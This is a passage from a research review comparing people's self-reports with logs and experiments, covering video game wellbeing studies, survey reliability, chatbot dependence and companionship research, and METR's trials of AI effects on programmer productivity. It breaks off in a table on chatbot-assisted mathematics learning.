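Game publishers automatically record when people play, and a few have shared these records with researchers. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) combined such records with surveys of players of *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville* and *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*. Players rated how often they had felt six positive and six negative emotions in the past two weeks, and estimated how long they had played. Their estimates shared 15% to 16% of their variance with the records, which is about as poor as estimates of phone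 use.

For every ten extra hours of recorded play over the two weeks, wellbeing was 0.10 standard deviations higher among *Plants vs. Zombies* players and 0.06 higher among *Animal Crossing* players. With estimated hours, the differences were 0.05 (not statistically significant) and 0.07. The poor estimates therefore did not inflate the link with wellbeing. They may have hidden it in *Plants vs. Zombies*, and they made almost no difference in *Animal Crossing*. Perhaps people who enjoy a game feel less guilty about their hours than people who worry about their phones, but Johannes and colleagues did not test this. Fewer than 2% of the players they invited took part.

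A larger follow-up, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), surveyed 38,935 players of seven games three times. It looked at whether people who played more than usual in one fortnight felt different in the next. An extra hour a day changed later mood by somewhere between −0.09 and 0.16 points on a 13-point scale, which is too little to matter in practice. Players' reasons for playing mattered more. When their intrinsic motivation, such as enjoyment and a sense of choice, rose by one point on a seven-point scale, their later life satisfaction rose by about 0.18 points out of ten. Many players left the study between surveys, and those who left had reported lower life satisfaction, so the later surveys underrepresented the least satisfied players.

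Both studies recorded only one game per player. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used records covering 150 Nintendo Switch games for 703 American adults. It found no link between hours played and life satisfaction, mood, depressive symptoms or general wellbeing, but the results were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. The records omitted games from other publishers, which made up 37% of playing time on the console. Just over half the participants had no recorded play in the two weeks before the survey. *Open Play*, a newer dataset of about 2,000 people, includes records from Nintendo Switch, Steam and Xbox.

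Ballou and colleagues also asked whether gaming had supported or interfered with five parts of the players' lives, such as work and daily routines. These ratings were related to wellbeing, as the addiction scores were in Shaw and colleagues' studies. One explanation is that how gaming fits into a player's life matters more than how many hours they play. But a player in a low mood could easily rate both gaming and life poorly. The follow-up with seven games offers somewhat better evidence for the first explanation, because motivation in one fortnight predicted satisfaction in the next. Even so, a long period of low mood could still affect both.

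### How well wellbeing scales measure feelings

Researchers can check people's reports of use against a log, but they have to judge wellbeing scales indirectly because no log records how a person feels.

One method is to repeat the questions after a short interval. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, did this with 229 women, two weeks apart. The two sets of answers correlated at a modest 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for the balance of good and bad feelings over a day. Some of the disagreement reflects real change, because a person's life can change in two weeks and feelings vary from day to day. The measures are reliable enough to compare large groups, but small changes in one person's answers are hard to interpret.

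Researchers can also compare a scale with a diagnosis. Shaw and colleagues report that the nine-item depression questionnaire, with a cutoff of 10, correctly identifies 88% of people with major depression and 88% of people without it. The anxiety questionnaire correctly identifies 89% of people with generalised anxiety disorder and 82% of those without it. These are impressive results for such short questionnaires, although a clinician's diagnosis also depends heavily on what the patient says. The questionnaires are less useful for identifying individual cases. If 10% of a population is depressed, fewer than half of the people above the depression cutoff will have depression.

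The most persuasive evidence comes from people's later actions. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over several decades. People who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. A single rating of feelings also predicted these actions better than a combined set of economic and social variables. A general tendency to answer negatively could not produce this result by itself, because moving house and leaving a partner are actions rather than survey answers.

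But a scale can predict behaviour and still give misleading comparisons. Zhao's experiments show that the surrounding questions can change the answers substantially. Zhao also cites Garbarski and colleagues (2016), who found that people rated their health higher when the response options ran from "excellent" to "poor" than when they ran the other way. A survey team that wants to measure change can avoid much of this problem by keeping the surrounding questions and the order of the options the same in each survey.

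People also use rating scales differently. One person may rate an ordinary week 7 while another rates a similar week 5, so the difference between their ratings is weak evidence of who feels better. If each person uses the scale consistently, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each person's ratings over time.

### Response shift

Comparing a person's ratings over time fails when their standards change. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this change response shift. *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) distinguishes three forms. In recalibration, people change what the numbers mean to them, as when someone who has been through severe pain stops rating a headache as a 7. In reprioritisation, they change how much each part of their life matters to them, so friends might come to matter more than work.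 In reconceptualisation, they change their idea of what a good quality of life is.

Not all of this is error. A man who becomes unable to walk may find over several years that he enjoys his life as much as before, partly because he now cares about other things. If he reports the same satisfaction as he did earlier, his answer may be accurate. But he may also give the same rating while feeling worse than he used to, because he has lowered his idea of what a 7 requires.

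Researchers can look for recalibration by asking people to rate their earlier state again by their present standards, then comparing the new rating with the original. If a woman rated her mood 7 in January, and in June rates her January mood as a 5, her standard may have changed. But the second rating relies on memory, and her present mood may affect it. Comparison with a control group removes only the effect of changes in standards that both groups share. If using a product lowers people's expectations, randomly assigning some of them to use it will not separate a change in feeling from a change in standard.

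### What errors about use imply for reports of feeling

The best argument for self-reports of wellbeing is that they measure feelings more directly than they measure anything else. Most of the 19-hour weekly error in Sewall and colleagues' study probably arose because brief uses are hard to recall and add up, whereas a person rating their present mood doesn't have to count anything. And if low mood leads someone to overstate their screen time, their report of use is wrong, but a report of mood is supposed to vary with mood.

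Yang and colleagues make this distinction in their study of TikTok. They used their survey to learn how people felt about their use, which the logs could not show, and not to establish how long people watched. The answers were fairly consistent. Fewer than 1% of people who reported at most one of six signs of addiction agreed that they were addicted, compared with 55% of those who reported four or more. This consistency is not independent proof that the answers were accurate, because the same people answered both sets of questions in one sitting.

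Reports of use may also be more useful when people make them soon after the event. In experience sampling, people answer short questions several times a day. Verbeij and colleagues (2022) used this method with adolescents, and their paper's title states the main finding: *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity to digital trace measures*. In *Parental Smartphone Use and Children’s Emotional Well-Being in Everyday Family Life*, however, parents' reports of their phone use had some association with how they thought their children felt, while their device logs had none. The parents supplied both the reports of use and the ratings of their children, so a bad day could have affected both.

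The case for self-report is weaker for questions about the past. The depression and anxiety questionnaires ask how often a symptom has bothered someone over two weeks, and the game studies asked how often players had felt each emotion. Respondents have to remember and roughly count, much as they do when they estimate how often they pick up their phones, and their current mood may affect what they remember. The evidence on phone use supports the OECD's advice to ask about the past day or less, but it is only a weak reason to doubt that someone who reports feeling miserable now is miserable.

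There is much more reason to doubt answers that combine a feeling with a claim about behaviour or its causes than answers that only report a feeling, such as "I feel anxious". "I use this chatbot too much" also depends on how much the person uses it and how much they think is acceptable, and "it makes me less anxious" requires a comparison with how they would have felt without it. People can sincerely feel that their use is excessive, or that it helps them, and be wrong about the amount or the effect.

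## Chatbot use and dependence: surveys against logs and conversations

Researchers have compared people's reports with logs much less often for chatbots than for phones and social media. McKinley, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) did so in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Psychological Correlates*, using up to 90 days of web browsing history shared by 499 university students and 455 members of the public. On average, AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's, and a few students made most of their group's visits to AI sites (summarised in Dolan, 2025, *Most people rarely use AI*).

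McKinley and colleagues also asked the members of the public how often they used AI. The answers correlated only moderately with the browsing records. Psychologists usually call a correlation moderate if it is between about 0.3 and 0.5, so people seem to report their AI use about as poorly as their phone use.

However, the browsing records had large gaps because they came only from Google Chrome and did not cover phone apps. Like the laptop software in Junco's Facebook study, they could make accurate answers look exaggerated. A count of visits is also a rough measure of use, since a visit may last a minute or an hour. The correlation therefore probably understates how well people know their own AI use.

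ChatGPT's own conversation records, which users can export, avoid some of these problems. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared anonymised exports with survey answers. The comparison covered how often, for how long and at what times of day people used ChatGPT, how long their prompts were, and what tasks they used it for. Voncken found that surveys give a workable idea of how much people use ChatGPT, but easily miss short, repeated or technical exchanges.

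Voncken's result is more favorable to self-reports than McKinley and colleagues' result, but Voncken asked an easier question, because the thesis compared groups and did not link anyone's answers to their own export. A group's average answer can be close to the logged average while individual answers are far from the logs, as with the iPhone owners in Ellis and colleagues' study.

### Uses that people forget or don't count

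Questions about a specific use of AI can produce much larger discrepancies, but *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between two ways of asking. The researchers asked 504 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study there. About 11% said yes. Another 1,996 workers saw the same statement in a list and reported only how many items were true, so nobody could tell which ones. This method gave an estimate of 14%. Since the difference was not statistically significant, there is no clear sign that embarrassment kept people from admitting they had used AI.

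The researchers also matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their Prolific records. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

The 68% and the 11% come from different samples, so the gap between them does not measure how much people misreport. All 408 donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of the surveyed workers. But if the weekly users in the survey resembled the donors, at least about 43% of all the surveyed workers would have used ChatGPT on a study.

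The word "ever" in the survey question may explain part of the remaining gap. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each in the analysis, and one assisted answer was enough to count a donor as a user, as was one mistake by the language model that classified the conversations. Only 13.5% of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions, which is close to the share of surveyed workers who said they had ever done it. Perhaps people asked whether they have ever done something think about whether they usually do it.

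Logs can also reveal changes that users would struggle to report. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026, and labelled them with a language model. Over time, more of the participants treated ChatGPT as a companion. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one of its suggestions about how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A participant who remembered following a suggestion would be unlikely to know the share of conversations in which this happened.

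Surveys and logs can differ without either being wrong. Of 300 people surveyed, 45% said they used ChatGPT for medical advice, while health accounted for about 10% of the activity in their logs. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of activity, so someone who asked about a rash once a month would add as much to the first as someone who asked every day.

### Emotional use among heavy voice users

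OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies of how people use ChatGPT emotionally, one on the live product and one as a controlled trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first in full. That study looked at Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. It compared heavy users, defined as anyone among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on any day of the study, with a random sample of other voice users.

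In November 2024, a pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions. The survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the comparison group. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group called it a friend.

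The conversations differed more. Phang and colleagues used a language model to check transcripts for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. Staff did not read the conversations. Every sign was more common among heavy users, and a few, including pet names, were more than twice as common.

Both results could hold even if everybody answered accurately, because a few people accounted for most of the emotional use. For most signs of emotional use, the majority of heavy users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. These signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. The results therefore don't show that heavy users are unaware of how emotional their conversations are, or unwilling to admit it.

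Suppose ChatGPT uses a pet name in 2% of the comparison group's conversations. If it does so at the same rate with nine in ten heavy users, but in 22% of conversations with the remaining tenth, the average for heavy users is 4%, twice the comparison group's rate. If that tenth also answer two points higher on the five-point "friend" question, the average answer among heavy users rises by only 0.2 points. An average survey score can therefore hide a large change in a small group of users, even if they all answer honestly.

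The people who answered the survey may also have been quite different from the heavy users whose conversations the researchers analysed. The survey pop-up appeared only on the website, and people could ignore it, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

Linking people's answers to their own conversations is a better test. Phang and colleagues did this for about 400 users who completed the survey and spoke mostly English with ChatGPT. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it in a larger share of their conversations. ChatGPT also used pet names with them more often.

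This is evidence in favour of self-reports, since people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot matched the way they talked to it. But that relationship is easier to report than most of what a company would want to know. People who regard a chatbot as a friend presumably know that they do, and may say so in the conversation itself. They may be much less aware of how much they depend on it, and the match does not show whether the friendship is good for them.

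### The 28-day trial

The second study was a randomised trial with 981 participants, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and assigned each to one of nine conditions. The conditions combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice, and a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics, and any topic the participant chose).

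Logs recorded how long participants spent with the chatbot. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, so most people did little more than the researchers asked, although one person averaged nearly 28 minutes. The four outcomes were all self-reported: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Fang and colleagues measured both loneliness and socialising to distinguish feeling isolated from having little social contact. But because both measures were self-reported, a low mood could have made people report more loneliness and less contact with friends, even if their social lives had not changed.

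Participants reported being slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less at the end of the trial than at the start. The trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused the changes instead.

Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use than others who had started with similar scores. The coefficient was largest for dependence, at 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between total time and change in socialising, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change. The time was taken from logs, so these results cannot be due to people misjudging their own use.

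But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and those who had less social contact at the start tended to use it slightly more. Heavy use may have reduced participants' contact with other people, or a bad month may have led to both heavy use and less contact.

Random assignment provides stronger evidence about the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation. At a given amount of use, people assigned to either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people assigned to text. But the type of chatbot also affected how much people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the engaging voice. Comparing people who used ChatGPT for six minutes a day therefore matches unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice, and these groups no longer differ only by chance.

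Random assignment also does not solve the problem of response shift. An engaging voice might make people less dependent on the chatbot, or it might only make them fonder of it and so less inclined to describe the same habit as a need. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports assume accurate and truthful answers. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with MIT, adds that self-reports may not capture users' true feelings.

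Many people also dropped out. Only 981 of the 2,539 participants recruited finished the study, even though the researchers paid $100 for completing it. Each condition ended with about 109 people, and none with fewer than 99, so no condition seems to have lost far more than the others. But different kinds of people may have left each one. If lonely people found the neutral voice tiresome and quit, that condition would appear to have made its users less lonely.

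Participants who began with high loneliness, dependence or problematic use tended to have lower scores at the end, and those who began by socialising a lot tended to socialise less. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean. A very high score is often partly due to chance, so the next one is usually closer to the average. If a scale has a reliability of 0.7, a group that scores two standard deviations above the average will probably score only about 1.4 above it next time, even if nothing has changed. A company that tested a new model on its most dependent users could therefore see their scores improve even if the model had not helped them.

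In the trial, the researchers also compared people's answers with their conversations. Participants who reported more loneliness at the start later showed more signs of emotional use, and those who reported more socialising showed fewer. Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for initial scores on dependence or problematic use. The conversations therefore matched what people reported about their social lives better than what they reported about their relationship with the chatbot. One reason may be that hardly anyone reported much dependence. The average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little variation to compare with the conversations.

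### What dependence scales miss

People who score low on a dependence scale may still feel dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. It asked whether they considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots, what they thought dependence meant, and how far they agreed with statements from existing scales.

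Seventy-four participants called themselves dependent. Their typical answers to some of the statements, compared with those of the other 216, were as follows:

| Statement | Answer scale | Median, self-described dependent | Median, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot | 1 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available | 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
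| I rely too much on AI chatbots | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 |

The people who felt dependent agreed with these statements more than the others did, and the correlations between the statements in the table and self-described dependence ranged from 0.39 to 0.50. The statements therefore capture part of what users mean by dependence. But the overall scores of both groups were on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. A researcher could still use the scales to compare two groups of users, but one who took agreement as the threshold for dependence would miss most of the people who said they were dependent.

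The participants' accounts help explain the mismatch. Many scales are based on addiction research and measure distress, craving and attachment. The young adults instead described using chatbots constantly and for everything, saving time with them, and handing over their learning, decisions and emotional problems to them. One programmer had gone from writing code to reviewing it and felt their skills weakening. Another participant had passed a maths class by depending completely on AI. Only five of the 74 participants said they used chatbots for companionship.

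Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the others several times a week. Session length did not differ significantly between the two groups. This resembles Yang and colleagues' finding that TikTok users with high addiction scores returned sooner but did not have longer sessions, although the TikTok result came from logs and the chatbot result from people's estimates.

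When users call themselves dependent but their scores on a scale don't indicate dependence, it isn't obvious which measure is right. Milton and colleagues had no logs or tests of skill, so they could only compare self-reports with other self-reports. Some participants may have called themselves dependent because they used chatbots often, or because they had heard that young people are dependent. The scales may also be designed to measure a more severe problem. But if a company wants to know whether people can still write, study or decide things for themselves, a scale about emotional need is a poor choice, however accurately people answer it.

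The results also affect how to interpret the 28-day trial, whose measures of emotional dependence and problematic use came from two of the scales that Milton and colleagues drew on. The trial's low averages are reasonable evidence that few participants felt a strong emotional need for ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that participants had not begun to rely on it for work or decisions. The LLM-D12, which has six items about tasks and decisions, may be closer to what the young adults described.

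### Companion chatbots

How people describe their own use also depends heavily on how they are asked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with characters such as fictional heroes, romantic partners or therapists. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories containing 4,664 sessions.

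When asked for their main reason for using the chatbots, 11.8% of participants chose companionship. But 51.0% of all participants used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when they briefly described the relationship in their own words. Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

These figures do not show that most users hide or overlook their need for company. The first question allowed only one answer, so someone who used Character.AI mainly for fun and partly for company would correctly choose entertainment. The last figure includes anyone with at least one companionship conversation, and donors shared an average of about 20 conversations. If only 12% of sessions were for companionship, and these were spread randomly, someone with 20 sessions would have a 92% chance of having at least one.

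The classification of the chats is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues note that affection and romance can be part of a story the user is making up with a character. A transcript may look the same whether the user is lonely or enjoys writing romantic fiction, so the user's own answer may be better evidence.

The different measures of companionship use agreed better about its link to wellbeing. Participants who chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower wellbeing than others who used them equally intensively. The same was true of those who described the relationship in companionship terms and, among donors, of those with a larger share of companionship sessions. The result for donors cannot be due only to unhappy people describing their chatbot use differently, because it measured companionship from conversations. But it does not show whether companionship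 use lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek companionship.

Following people over time can help with that question. For the later study *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively in the first survey also tended to use them more intensively in the second, and to use them more for companionship and share more personal matters with them. According to the paper's subtitle, sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less interaction with other people.

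The evidence for this is weaker than the subtitle suggests. Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, after controlling for earlier wellbeing and later use. The link was indirect, through chatbot use in the second survey, which people reported at the same time as their wellbeing and the hours they spent with others. Someone having a bad month could report heavy chatbot use, little time with friends and low wellbeing. The effect by way of time with other people was also very small, with a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing for an increase of one standard deviation in chatbot use.

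Logs of chatbot use would have helped, because mood could then have influenced only two of the three measures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that errors of recall and reporting may have affected their results, and recommend that future studies combine self-reports with behavioural data.

### People who share their logs

Studies that check self-reports against logs usually depend on volunteers, who may differ from other users. Eligibility rules account for some of the difference. To follow people over time, Karnam and colleagues accepted only those with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot service, only 837 of about 2.6 million users met both conditions, although many of those users had probably tried the service only once. Of Karnam and colleagues' 300 participants, 61% were male and only four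 were 65 or older.

Karnam and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025) reports that under 5% of 500 Americans recruited there had never used an AI chat model, compared with 66% of the American public. This gap need not distort comparisons of self-reports with logs, since those require people who use chatbots, but it makes Prolific a poor place to measure how common chatbot use or dependence is.

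Even among study participants, those who share their logs can differ from those who don't. In the 2025 Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues offered $4 for completing the questionnaire and another $20 for donating chats, but only about a fifth of participants donated. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and were more willing to tell chatbots personal things. They also reported lower wellbeing and less intensive use. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for intensity, but the regression table and its caption both show less intensive use.) Donors also chose which chats to share and could remove sensitive passages, so the donated chats may not represent even the donors' own use.

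Differences between participants who donate their chats and those who don't can change a study's conclusions. Across all 1,131 participants, more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher wellbeing (coefficient 0.27). In the analysis of donated chats, the same measure of intensity was not significantly associated with wellbeing (−0.08, confidence interval −0.27 to 0.12). A study of only the donors would have missed the positive relationship. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for who donated, but their model of donation included only age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the service. It left out intensity of use and willingness to share personal matters, both of which were related to donation.

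The people who returned for the second survey in *Living with AI Companions* differed in much the same way. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher wellbeing. Most of the dropout occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific. The two Character.AI studies had the same entry requirements and overlapping recruitment periods, so they may share many participants and should not count as fully independent evidence.

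Less intensive users were more willing to donate their chats and return, possibly because some people agree with most survey statements without much thought. Such people would report both intensive use and high wellbeing, and might be less willing to do the extra work of exporting their chats. If so, careless answers could partly explain the positive link between intensity and wellbeing in the full sample, and the donors would give the more accurate result. The studies do not establish whether this explanation is correct, so the donors' results are not necessarily the biased ones.

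In Sehgal and colleagues' study, selection appears to have mattered less. The 408 workers came from a group of 767 who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier project. When the researchers asked the whole group for their Prolific records as well, 425 agreed. Those who agreed and those who did not had used ChatGPT about equally, with medians of about 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day, and there were no large demographic differences between them. This suggests that the second request introduced little selection, but the comparison leaves out more than 2,100 other people who qualified for the earlier project but did not complete it and donate a history.

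## What users notice about an AI's effects on their work, learning and opinions

Users cannot observe how things would have gone without an AI assistant, and logs do not record it. Researchers can estimate the assistant's effect by randomly allowing it for some people or tasks and not others. If they also ask participants what difference it made, they can compare the answers with the measured effect.

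Users can misjudge how an AI has affected them because they lack information, such as a test result or the time a job would have taken without the AI. They can also have the information and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A company could give a student a missing test score, but more information may do little for someone who misread what they already had.

### Experienced programmers and their speed

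In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can judge an AI's effect on their work. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each job. The programmers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

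The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, so the programmers' later estimate was off by 39 percentage points. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the programmers' own, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

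The slowdown was found among programmers who knew their projects extremely well and were using the tools of early 2025. Newer tools are much better. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened will stay relevant longer, because it concerns how people judge a tool rather than how good the tool is.

The programmers in this trial recorded how long they had spent on each job, and the researchers used those self-reports to calculate the slowdown. (They also had screen recordings of many jobs, and other ways of measuring the time gave similar results.) The programmers' reports of how long each job took were therefore usable, even though their report of how AI had affected those times was badly wrong. Their forecasts were also wrong about whether AI would shorten the jobs, but they did indicate which jobs would be long. Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for jobs with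 AI and 0.59 for jobs without, well above the correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged media use.

Each programmer did some jobs with AI and some without, but only about 15 in total, and the jobs ranged from minutes to hours. Suppose job times averaged two hours, with a standard deviation just as large. The average times for eight or nine jobs with AI and seven without would then typically differ by about an hour through chance alone, so a programmer could not detect a slowdown of some 20 minutes by comparing them.

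The programmers seem to have reported their expectations rather than their experience. Their average answer after the work was barely different from what they had expected before they started. If they had judged from their own few jobs, some would have concluded that AI helped and others that it hurt, but the average would have been close to the measured slowdown. A lack of information therefore can't be the whole explanation.

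The recordings suggest why the experience did not correct them. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Some said this took less effort. Easier work may well feel shorter, but the trial did not test this.

### METR's later results

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

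The researchers consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason, presumably the ones where AI would have helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some programmers also ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. This is a serious difficulty because the first trial relied on programmers' own reports of how long tasks took.

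*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. If this holds up, people have some idea of where AI will help them, even if they exaggerate how much.

Surveys give far larger figures. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, how AI affected their work. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead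 of a week, but the project may not have needed one.

METR is cautious about both sets of figures. It examined seven people who had put the change in value at ten times or more in at least two answers. It could see the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected.

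AI now clearly speeds up some expert work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating research at the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR used data on model performance, computing power and staffing as well as employee surveys, so the conclusion does not rest only on what employees believed.

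None of this shows how accurate workers' estimates are today. Workers could easily be right that AI makes them faster but wrong about how much. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had both asked people about their productivity gains and measured those gains by experiment.

### Time and effort on small tasks

Ordinary users make a similar mistake on jobs that take a minute or two. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. They asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need. A second sample of 1,001 people completed tasks either alone or with a chatbot, while a hidden timer ran, and rated their effort on a seven-point scale.

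| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Time saved | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort without AI | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People accurately predicted how long the tasks would take them unaided and how much effort the tasks would need with AI. Their main error was in predicting the time with AI, which was double what they expected. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 49 seconds, longer than they had predicted for the whole task. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on the easier tasks people were ten seconds slower with the chatbot.

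The 600 people were making predictions, perhaps without having tried the tasks, so a further experiment with 592 people tested whether practice helps. Some participants were required to do two tasks with AI, while others did two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting with AI also made participants less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although those who chose AI again took about seven seconds longer. Most participants still leaned towards the correct answer, that easy tasks are quicker without AI.

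This looks more like misjudgement than missing information. The participants had just done the prompting and reading, and the earlier predictions suggest that people have a good sense of how long such tasks take them unaided, so they had at least rough information about the time taken with and without AI.

Yu and colleagues also argue that people don't realise how often they use AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. One sample said they would prefer to use AI on 33% of the tasks, while a different sample, with a chatbot on the screen beside the answer box, used it on 47%. The first sample gave preferences rather than predictions, and having a chatbot within reach encourages idle use. Some participants prompted it only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. Nobody in the study reported on their own past use, so the result can't be compared directly with studies that check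 surveys against logs.

People may judge effort better than they judge speed or success. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment by Liang et al. (2025) in which people completed search tasks with both Bing Chat and ordinary Bing Search. They needed fewer clicks and less time with the chatbot and felt more successful, but performed no better. This gives some reason to believe users who say an assistant made a job easier, but less reason to believe those who say it made them better at the job, because people can mistake ease for success.

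### Learning mathematics with a chatbot

A student who practises with a chatbot can see how many problems they solve with its help, but not how many they could now solve alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in high school mathematics. One group of students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, a second with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and a third without AI. All of them then took a test on the same topic without help.

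KQED, an American public broadcaster, reported the practice and test results below, and PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported the students' views.

| | Practice problems solved, against no AI | Test score, against no AI | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower | Learned as much as the others |
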